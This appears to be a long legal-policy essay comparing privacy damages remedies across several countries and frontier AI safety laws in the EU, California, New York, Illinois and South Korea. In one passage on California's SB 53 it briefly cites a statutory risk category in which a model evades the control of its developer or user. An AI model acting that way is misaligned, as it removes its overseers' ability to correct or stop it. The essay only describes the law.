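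Awards are much lower than these ceilings. In 2014 it became public that more than 100 million records had been stolen from three credit card companies, and courts typically awarded 100,000 won per person. Some victims get nothing. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected claims by customers of the oil company GS Caltex because the police had recovered the stolen data before outsiders could use it.

South Koreans can go to a mediation committee instead of suing, and the committee can handle a dispute jointly if at least 50 people have suffered similar harm. Almost 4,000 people applied after the SK Telecom leak, and in November 2025 the committee proposed 300,000 won for each. Mediation binds a company only if it accepts, and SK Telecom refused. If all of the roughly 23 million people affected had later received the same offer, it would have cost the company almost 7 trillion won, about fifty times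 its fine, so a company has a strong reason to refuse even a modest proposal.

Approved associations can go to court if mediation fails, but as of 2025 they could only ask a judge to stop the violation. Each victim therefore still had to claim damages individually or join a suit by name.

| Link | India, from May 2027 | Singapore | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Hollow until the Board has members | Kept | Kept | Kept |
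| Damages | Dropped | Weakened | Kept | Strengthened |
| Group action | Dropped | Dropped from the data protection act | Strengthened, but only for prosecutors and approved bodies | Weakened for suits, with group mediation added |

Le and colleagues list the rights to complain and to seek damages among those in the Philippines' 2012 act. The act also lets the privacy commission itself award compensation.

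### One customer in four legal systems

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example leaks its 12 million customers' names and addresses in June 2027. One customer had moved to escape a violent former partner. She sleeps badly for months but loses no money, and there is no sign that he has seen the data.

In Germany, she has a good claim. Her history makes her fear better founded than most customers', and the retailer cannot prove it was blameless, because it was grossly negligent. She might receive more than the €100 suggested for loss of control alone.

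In India, a customer must first complain to the retailer, which has up to 90 days to respond, before she can complain to the Board. The Board could fine the retailer up to 2.5 billion rupees, but she would receive none of it. The Board can also send her complaint to mediation, where the retailer might agree to pay her. The Act doesn't mention compensation, though she could argue that the Board can order it under its power to issue any "directions" it considers necessary.

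However, her claim would probably have failed under Section 43A too, because a name and address are not sensitive data and she has lost no money. The repeal does more damage to someone whose leaked bank details lead to a theft.

In Singapore, she can sue for distress if it is more than trivial and the leak directly caused it. She would have little idea how much compensation to expect, because Reed won orders, not money. An order to destroy the data would not help her, since copies are already circulating.

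In South Korea, she could claim up to 3 million won without putting a monetary value on her distress, though judging by past awards she would probably get closer to 100,000 won. She could instead join a group mediation, but the retailer could reject the result.

### Can a regulator replace private suits?

The main argument for leaving enforcement to a regulator is that most victims of a leak suffer too little harm to justify a lawsuit. A regulator can demand a company's records and examine the whole violation, while thousands of individual cases would repeat the same evidence. It can also ignore people who manufacture claims, as the optician's subscriber allegedly did. If each of the 37.5 million people in the Coupang leak received 100,000 won, the total would be 3.75 trillion won, about nine times the fine for the leak. A legislature could reasonably prefer one large fine to liability that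 depends on how many people sue.

This argument works best for deterrence, but it leaves open who compensates a person who has lost money or has a well-founded fear. Companies sometimes offer compensation voluntarily, but they choose the terms. Coupang, for example, promised customers vouchers worth 50,000 won, of which only 5,000 won could be used in its main shop.

Public enforcement also depends on a regulator that is willing and able to act. India's empty Board does not meet that condition, and neither does Vietnam's police ministry when the complaint is about the police. Even a good regulator has to set priorities, and may never take up a case like Reed's, which involved one investor and one former consultant.

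Cost discourages private suits. The number of shareholder suits in Japan rose sharply only after the legislature cut the court fee, and few people will hire a lawyer to win €100. A right to damages is worth little to most victims without group actions, fixed sums or a cheap tribunal. A country that distrusts lawsuits could follow the Philippines and let the regulator award compensation, but this would not help people where the regulator does not exist or is not independent of the government.

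### Individual claims under AI safety laws

The main frontier AI safety laws give harmed people no claim for damages. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, but it does not require the authority to report the outcome, and it gives the complainant no right to sue if the authority does not respond. The European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models, and the act gives a specific right to complain about these only to companies that build products on them. Consumer bodies can use the 2020 directive to bring collective actions over violations of the act.

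The Commission planned a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised rules on defective products do cover software sold from 9 December 2026. They allow claims for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so the anxious customer would need a diagnosis.

In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The only individuals who can sue under it are certain employees of AI developers, if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. New York's RAISE Act also relies on the state for enforcement and creates no private right to sue. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no damages clause and mainly protects "users" rather than everyone an AI system affects.

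People can still sue under ordinary law. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California for negligence and selling a defective product. A safety statute might help such claimants indirectly, because a developer's published safety framework can show what risks it knew about and what precautions it promised.

Damages may be of limited use after a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the largest disasters. But without private claims, victims usually cannot enforce the safety duties themselves if the attorney general or the Commission does nothing about a violation. The EU's act had no right to damages to copy, so copying did not cause this gap. Vietnam's AI law of 2025 does require an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system to compensate people harmed by the system, even if the organisation followed the rules.

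## Which frontier AI safety rules have been copied so far?

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's frontier AI safety law, partly word for word. Hardly any country has copied the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models, although South Korea and Vietnam followed other parts of the act. The EU and Californian laws are also similar, but probably because the same companies and experts influenced both.

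### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties for model developers on those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

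Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Most of that detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

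OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has all four duties, but must find another way to show that it meets them.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had held this power for only four months, so even a total lack of fines would be weak evidence that the duties do not work.

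In 2026 the EU also amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not the start of enforcement against general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The Commission therefore cannot make the Code binding on Meta, and there is still no official technical standard for these models that could replace the Code.

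### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required developers to put safety measures in place before training began, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. Developers could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters.

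Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which followed that report. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

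Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing it, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report.

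The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. If a model helped a fraudster steal $2 billion while the fraudster directed every step, the risk would probably fall outside the definition despite the size of the loss. The EU's idea of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights.

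California lets each developer decide, in its own framework, how much risk is too much. The state does not approve the framework, but it can penalise the developer for breaking it. A developer that makes few commitments therefore has few it can be penalised for breaking, although its framework must address ten listed topics and it may not make materially false statements about how it handles catastrophic risk.

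### Comparing the four laws

The California column below follows the text of the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The New York column follows the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). Most of the Illinois details come from *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
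|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | California's thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | California's thresholds |
| Safety framework | Only in the voluntary Code | Required and public | Required and public | Required and public |
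| Transparency report | Report to the AI Office, under the Code | Public, for each new model | Public, for each new model | Public, for each new model |
| Whistleblower protection | General EU directive | For employees who handle serious safety risks | None in the act | For employees who handle serious safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
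| Responsible agency | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency management agency; attorney general sues |
| In force | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California's penalty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. India similarly replaced a percentage with a fixed cap for privacy fines, which also favours the largest companies.

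The EU's law also covers more models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Both figures are probably too low by now, because companies have released new models and seldom publish how much computation they used.

Working from the statutes matters because the published summaries contain mistakes. KPMG's table, for instance, presents a mandatory filing about a developer's ownership as unique to Illinois, but New York had already adopted one with the same fine of $1,000 a day. In August 2026, KPMG also described New York's amendments as still awaiting a vote, although the state's code had included the amended version since April (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). CSIS gives the start date of California's law as January 2027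 instead of January 2026.

### How New York came to copy California

In June 2025, before SB 53 became law, New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the bill as considerably stricter than California's law. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's penalties, set at 10% and 30% of training cost, would have come to the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train, which was about the cheapest newly trained model that bill would have covered.

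Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with SB 53's. In December 2025 she signed the legislature's version after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called her proposed amendments a "complete rewrite". Legislators won back some provisions, but the final text dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

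The final text of New York's law was almost certainly drawn from California's. California's law begins by citing AI's potential for "wildfire forecasting and prevention", an obvious concern for that state, and New York's repeats the phrase. The two laws' definitions of frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents are almost identical.

New York even kept a cross-reference that no longer fits. Both laws require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and both exempt those summaries from public-records requests. California's exemption refers to its transparency section, which contains the duty to send the summaries. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, but its exemption still refers to the transparency section. On Miller's account of copying to save effort, we would expect small faults like this.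 But the main motive here was political, so a fault in the text is poor evidence of why a legislature copied it.

New York's drafters deliberately departed from California's law in other places. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York also gave its new office the power to write further rules, whereas California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature update the law's definitions.

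New York also requires a large developer to file an ownership statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This may prove one of the act's more reliable provisions, because in the aviation audits countries did better at checking companies before they could operate than at inspecting them afterwards. But the filing mainly identifies the developer and gives the state no power to judge whether a model is safe.

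New York's RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections in California's law. The drafters also left out California's statement that such protections are a key means of transparency, so the omission was probably deliberate. New York's general labour law limits the loss, because it already protects employees who report lawbreaking or a serious danger to public health. But the RAISE Act has no equivalent to California's requirement that large developers provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

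New York kept the framework and the transparency report from California's law, SB 53, strengthened the penalty and dropped the whistleblower protections. The result compares much less favourably with New York's original bill, which banned risky releases. The state lost that ban by copying SB 53, which had none. Even an accurate copy can therefore leave a state with a weaker law than it first proposed.

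New York also copied an enforcement gap. Both laws require smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the main penalty sections apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up could easily train a model above the threshold before it has much revenue. It would have to publish a report, but neither law sets a penalty if it does not.

### Illinois combines the two

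Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that it was modelled on the bills in California and New York, and the text published by the Illinois General Assembly uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), followed California so closely that it proposed a public computing project called "ILCompute", after California's "CalCompute".

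The final Illinois law takes whistleblower protections from California's law, and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations and an ownership filing requirement from New York's. KPMG's comparison suggests that Illinois left out one strong part of California's protections, the employee's right to seek a court order and recover legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws use the same template and calls compulsory outside audits the most notable addition. SB 1047 had also included annual audits, so Illinois restored a duty that California had given up after the veto.

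It is too early to compare how the three states use their laws, because New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027. Federal law could also override them. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, published in June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

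The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues provides the broadest evidence from outside the United States. It covers the EU and nineteen countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose places with no frontier developer of their own, which excluded the United States and China. The study also does not cover Vietnam.

Five researchers collected 101 laws, official guidelines, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. Each document defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or addressed a risk specific to such models, such as loss of control. The researchers recorded each relevant section as a provision and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and checking claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.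 They also noted who had to do what, and whether the text was legally binding. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence, which most lists of AI laws do not do.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the 382 provisions were in binding law, and a third were recommendations from bodies that could not enforce them. Only the EU had binding general AI law in all four areas. Brazil's binding rules, for example, applied only to particular fields, such as the courts and elections. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries have "converged on the form" of governing these models but not on its legal force.

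Similarly, only five of the twenty binding documents define general-purpose AI or a similar concept, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. A government can easily adopt a precise definition in a strategy paper, where nobody has to decide whether a particular company is covered.

The 22% is a rough measure. The researchers usually counted one provision per section, so a guideline with twenty short sections counts for more than a statute with one strong duty. They also coded what documents require, not what happens in practice, which can make a country's rules look weaker than they are. For example, Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

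The EU scores high partly because the researchers based their definitions and four areas on the AI Act, together with work by the OECD and the G7. A country that regulates AI in some other way is therefore likely to appear to have gaps. The researchers acknowledge this and also warn against generalising from their non-random sample. The study is a working paper, and its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but its findings count an article of South Korea's law as such a duty.

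The study's main limitation as evidence about copying is that it records how similar rules are, but not where they came from. A voluntary testing guide in Singapore may be a weakened copy of the EU's duty, or Singapore's officials may have written it without the EU in mind. The low share of binding law is therefore not evidence that countries weakened strong rules when they copied them.

### Copying or parallel development?

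CSIS argues that American and European rules are similar because governments, companies and experts developed the same ideas together between 2023 and 2025. It calls this "coevolution" and says the similarities do not come from a Brussels effect.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations while the EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models. Most of the state bills later used that number, and CSIS says it was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks, more than a year before any of the state laws required them to.

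The proposals also involved some of the same people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that worked on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was a vice-chair in the Code's drafting and co-wrote the report that led to SB 53. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, commented on nearly all of the proposals, as did many of the same campaign groups.

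The timing is better evidence than the overlap of people. An expert who works on two laws can easily carry a rule from one to the other, and legal transplants have often spread this way, as when Hübbe brought the land registration practice of the Hanseatic cities to South Australia. But we would expect to find shared experts in either case, so the wording and the source the legislators named are more useful evidence.

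On those tests, CSIS is probably right about California and the EU. SB 53 shares little wording with the AI Act, uses a different threshold and defines risk much more narrowly. Its opening findings credit the Californian experts' report and never mention the EU. They also state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". If California copied anyone, it was these companies, whose voluntary practice it mostly turned into a legal duty.

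New York did not arrive at California's rules independently. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned risky releases and imposed much larger penalties, but the governor pressed for California's text and the legislature adopted most of it. CSIS partly accepts this account, since it describes a "lock-in effect" in which other states moved quickly towards SB 53 once California had passed it. Illinois's law openly followed the same model.

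It therefore makes sense to treat SB 53 as the source law for New York and Illinois, and to ask what each state dropped or strengthened. The same question is misleading for California and the EU, because California was not working from the EU's text. SB 53's penalties are lower than the AI Act's, but copying did not cause that difference.

Other countries have rarely copied the AI Act, which is also consistent with CSIS's view. Schwab and colleagues found that countries had adopted the act's category of high-risk uses, but that none in their sample had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Bills that would go further have stalled. A Chilean expert told the researchers that the government's revised bill followed the AI Act closely and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for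 more than three years.

But this is weaker evidence than it seems. The EU's duties for these models are little more than a year old, and the GDPR also took years to spread. Most countries have many businesses that hold personal data but none that train frontier models, so they have less reason to copy frontier AI rules than data protection rules. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions to reward countries for copying it.

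The EU's rules could still spread through companies, though Schwab and colleagues report that scholars disagree about how likely this is. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the EU's paperwork only for Europe, which is much cheaper than running two systems for handling personal data. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that has made its model safer for Europe has little reason to build a less safe version for everyone else. Both arguments may be right about different duties. A safeguard trained into a model is likely to reach users in Chile or Kenya, even if the developer explains it only to the AI Office and not to their governments.

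## What did South Korea and Vietnam change when they followed the EU AI Act?

South Korea's AI Basic Act copies the EU's idea of stricter duties for risky uses of AI. But under the responsible ministry's guidelines, a company that buys AI software to screen job applicants has no duties and is instead among those to be protected. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry left the act's duty for the most capable models largely intact, but no Korean model was large enough for it to apply when the act took effect. Vietnam's AI law does give duties to companies that use the software, but it leaves much of the detail to the government.

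South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The main account of its origins is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), which translates the act's name as the "AI Framework Act". Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and later served on the presidential AI committee that told the ministry to amend the act. Readers can check his description of the laws against the legal texts, but his claims about officials' motives are harder to verify.

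### Why South Korea followed the EU

The EU's AI Act is a "horizontal" law, meaning one set of rules covers AI in hospitals, banks, schools and other fields. Japan and the United Kingdom mostly leave each field to its existing regulators. South Korea could have done the same, since it had no single market to harmonise and the EU offered no reward comparable to an adequacy decision.

Park attributes the choice first to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of a telecommunications regulator, which began as a postal agency and had already extended its authority to internet services and online platforms. A single law for all uses of AI gave the ministry an advantage over others competing to regulate the technology. The ministry also wanted a law quickly, partly because the Korean public and press tend to blame the government if an accident happens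 before there is a law to punish anyone.

Campaign groups wanted an EU-style law that banned some uses of AI. The ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the industry, and its officials have suggested informally that it accepted regulation to win the support of these groups and of progressive lawmakers. An earlier bill contained the principle "allow first, regulate later". The campaign groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed in 2024. The next parliament removed the principle and combined promotion and regulation in one act.

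Legislators also hurried because they wanted to be early with an AI law. They merged nineteen bills into one in November 2024 and passed it a month later. The committee that examined it also oversees broadcasting, a subject of constant partisan conflict. Eleven of its twenty members were former journalists, and only three had a background in science or technology. The chairman of a second committee said parliament should pass the bill first and fix any gaps by amendment. One result is that two paragraphs of Article 31 impose largely overlapping duties to label AI-generated content.

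On this account, the ministry resembles Miller's entrepreneurial promoter, who gains from bringing in a foreign law. It had good reason to keep the provisions that gave it authority, but less reason to keep those that burdened an industry it also wanted to promote. The ministry's later decisions fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that opinion abroad changed. Canada's AI bill, the source of the Korean term "high-impact AI", lapsed in January 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed delaying some of the EU's rules.

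### What the statute changed

The Korean act leaves out the EU's list of prohibited practices and does not ban any uses of AI. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, medical devices, hiring and lending. Under Article 34, a company that provides such a system must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

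The EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which are organisations that use them in their work. South Korea's statute gives nearly all its duties to a single category, the "AI business operator". This includes both companies that develop and provide AI and companies that use another firm's AI to provide AI products or services. The ministry therefore had to divide the duties between them later.

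South Korea's act also changed whom most of the duties protect. The EU's rules are meant to protect anyone a system affects, while South Korea's mostly protect "users", defined as those who receive an AI product or service. Park compares AI to a source of pollution, which can harm people who never bought the product. He suspects that a telecommunications regulator, used to protecting subscribers, was especially likely to miss this difference.

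The exception in South Korea's law is the impact assessment in Article 35, which covers people in general. A company that offers high-impact AI "shall endeavor" to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand, but the ministry cannot order an assessment or fine a company for skipping it. Public bodies must give priority to assessed products, so companies that sell to the government have a commercial reason to do an assessment. The EU, by contrast, makes a similar assessment compulsory for public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness.

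### How the ministry narrowed the law

In April 2025 a legislator proposed delaying the act's enforcement by three years, but the bill did not win enough support in committee. The ministry then reduced the act's effect in three main ways, through a set of guidelines and an implementing decree issued the day before the act came into force.

- Fewer systems count as high-impact. The guidelines largely exclude systems that leave the final decision to a person, so hiring software qualifies only if the hiring is fully automated. The ministry said that few current uses qualified, apart from highly automated self-driving cars. But the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the law for their own sector.
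- Organisations that only use AI have no duties as operators. The ministry put the emphasis on the word "provide" in the statute's definition. An employer that uses hiring software provides jobs, not AI, so the guidelines treat it as a user.
- Notice is easier to give. The statute requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI. The decree accepts a general statement in the packaging, the manual or the terms of use.

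Someone who compared only the Korean and European statutes would miss all of this. The change needed no vote in parliament, and a later minister could reverse it without one.

Korean courts could also reverse part of this by giving employers back the duties that the ministry removed. The guidelines do not bind judges, and Park argues that the statute's phrase "by use of" AI more naturally describes deployers, especially in an act modelled on the EU's. In Japan, by contrast, a Supreme Court ruling helped to keep the copied duty of loyalty from having any separate effect for decades.

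### A job application under both laws

Park illustrates the change with hiring software. One company develops it, a start-up resells it unchanged, an employer uses it, and a person applies for a job.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's act, as the ministry interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with the main duties | Operator, with duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with light duties | Operator, with many of the developer's duties |
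| Employer | Deployer, with duties | User, protected by the developer's and reseller's duties |
| Job applicant | Affected person, protected | Affected person, mostly unprotected |

Suppose the software wrongly gives low scores to people who have taken a career break. Under the EU's rules, the employer must tell applicants that it is using the software and assign a competent person to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. In South Korea, the developer and the reseller owe their duties to the employer. The employer may be much larger than the start-up that sold it the software, and could have protected itself through the contract.

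The ministry's guideline on operators' duties does recommend considering affected people as well, but Park sees no basis for this in the statute. Developers and resellers would also struggle to follow it, because they have no contact with applicants. The ministry also assigned the impact assessment to them rather than to the employer, so they have to guess how each customer will use the product.

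The comparison slightly overstates the EU's advantage. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, so an applicant in France cannot rely on them yet. South Korea's data protection act already lets applicants ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and its regulator imposes large fines.

Applicants may have even less protection when an employer develops its own software, because there is no outside developer or reseller with duties. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a similar example from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who spoke at a seminar in Seoul in November. A bank that uses its own AI to judge loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. The bank might then not tell applicants about the AI, so they would not know that they had an automated judgement to challenge. Kang asked the government to rule out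 this reading, but did not claim that banks are exempt.

In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, made the opposite complaint. It asked for nineteen changes to the rules on AI and objected that the act regulates AI used only inside a company in the same way as AI for customers (박, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, 2026). So nine months after the act took effect, lawyers and businesses still disagreed about whether it covers in-house AI. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about the duties to disclose and label AI (조, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026).

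### The duty for frontier models

Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training used more computation than a threshold set by decree. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must submit the results to the minister.

The decree sets three tests for a system, and the duty applies only if it meets them all:

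1. Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. Its risks could have a broad and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but well below South Korea's. One trained with 2 × 10^26 meets the first Korean test, but its developer could still dispute whether it meets the other two. The "state-of-the-art" test is odd for a safety law, because a model may stop meeting it when better models appear, even though it is no safer than before. In the EU, a model above the threshold is exempt from the duties only if its developer shows that it poses no systemic risk. Unlike the European Commission, the Korean minister has no power under the decree to designate models below the threshold.

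When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had been trained with as many as 10^26 operations, and he expected only a few American models to qualify. Epoch AI had estimated 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Park also doubted that training computation was still a good enough measure, since models increasingly gain ability from the computation they use while answering.

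The duty therefore fell almost entirely on foreign companies, which the ministry cannot easily reach. Article 36 deals with this by requiring large foreign operators without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, whose tasks include submitting the Article 32 results. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, a company needs a representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea. It may also need one if the ministry has fined it for defying an order.

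South Korea took its general approach to risky uses from Europe, but Article 32, its duty for frontier models, came from several places and is not simply a weaker copy of the EU's duties for the most capable models. Park connects it to the declarations that governments signed at the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and partly to California's vetoed SB 1047. Its threshold is also the same as the American one.

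### Orders, fines and the grace period

Article 40 lets the ministry investigate if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. The ministry can demand documents or send officials to a company. If it finds a violation of the main duties, including those in Article 32, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation.

Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won if a company does not tell users that a product relies on AI, does not appoint a required representative, or disobeys an order from the ministry. Violating Article 32 is not itself grounds for a fine, so a developer that has never assessed its model's risks pays nothing unless the ministry investigates, issues an order, and finds that the developer has ignored it.

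South Korea's AI act caps fines at 30 million won, or 0.003% of revenue for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover, which for the same company would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. South Korea's data protection commission fined Coupang more than 20,000 times the Korean AI act's maximum, so a general Korean reluctance to punish companies cannot explain the low cap.

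For at least the first year, the ministry will also generally refrain from using its powers to investigate or fine anyone, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. This grace period is the ministry's policy, not part of the statute. Korean press coverage in autumn 2026 was about companies' confusion over the rules, not about orders or fines, as expected during a grace period. The first real evidence of how the ministry uses its powers cannot come before 2027.

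### Is the law "all roar, no bite"?

The harshest assessment is *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article on the draft decree of September 2025 by Min, a privacy lawyer. Min called the framework "largely an empty shell". The ministry could have added new uses to the statute's list of high-impact areas but chose not to. The draft also excused companies that use AI from taking separate measures if the original developer had met its obligations. The framework also had small fines and a grace period, and Min concluded that the data protection act was the only Korean law with enough enforcement power to regulate AI.

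Min's criticism of the threshold is less convincing. It is ten times the EU's, but it is the same as California's and New York's. (Min gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The law counts the total used in training.)

Two other facts count against the "empty shell" description. First, the ministry changed little about the frontier duty. According to Park, it didn't need to, because the duty affects so few developers, and the ministry's safety guideline sets rigorous requirements for them. Second, the ministry can issue orders. If it suspended a popular chatbot in South Korea, the lost revenue could easily exceed the maximum fine.

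But an order has that effect only if the company obeys it, and the fine for disobeying is also capped at 30 million won. Large companies may comply anyway to avoid a public dispute with a government, as Japanese companies usually do when Japan's data protection commission issues a recommendation. The fine does little to deter a company that is willing to have such a dispute.

Article 32 is therefore weak but not hollow, because it states what a developer must do and who receives the results, and a ministry can order compliance. Min's description fits the high-impact duties better, since the ministry said they cover few current uses. Park, by contrast, thinks those duties are too demanding for developers and small resellers, who must protect customers that have more control over the system than they do. Min and Park disagree about whether companies have too few duties or the wrong ones, but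 on either account the job applicant gets little from the act.

### Amendments since January 2026

The presidential committee on AI strategy, which operates under the act, was among the act's first official critics. In an action plan finalised in February 2026, the committee told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect "affected persons" instead of "users" and divide the duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. The ministry set up a task force, but Park was unsure how much of this would reach the final bill.

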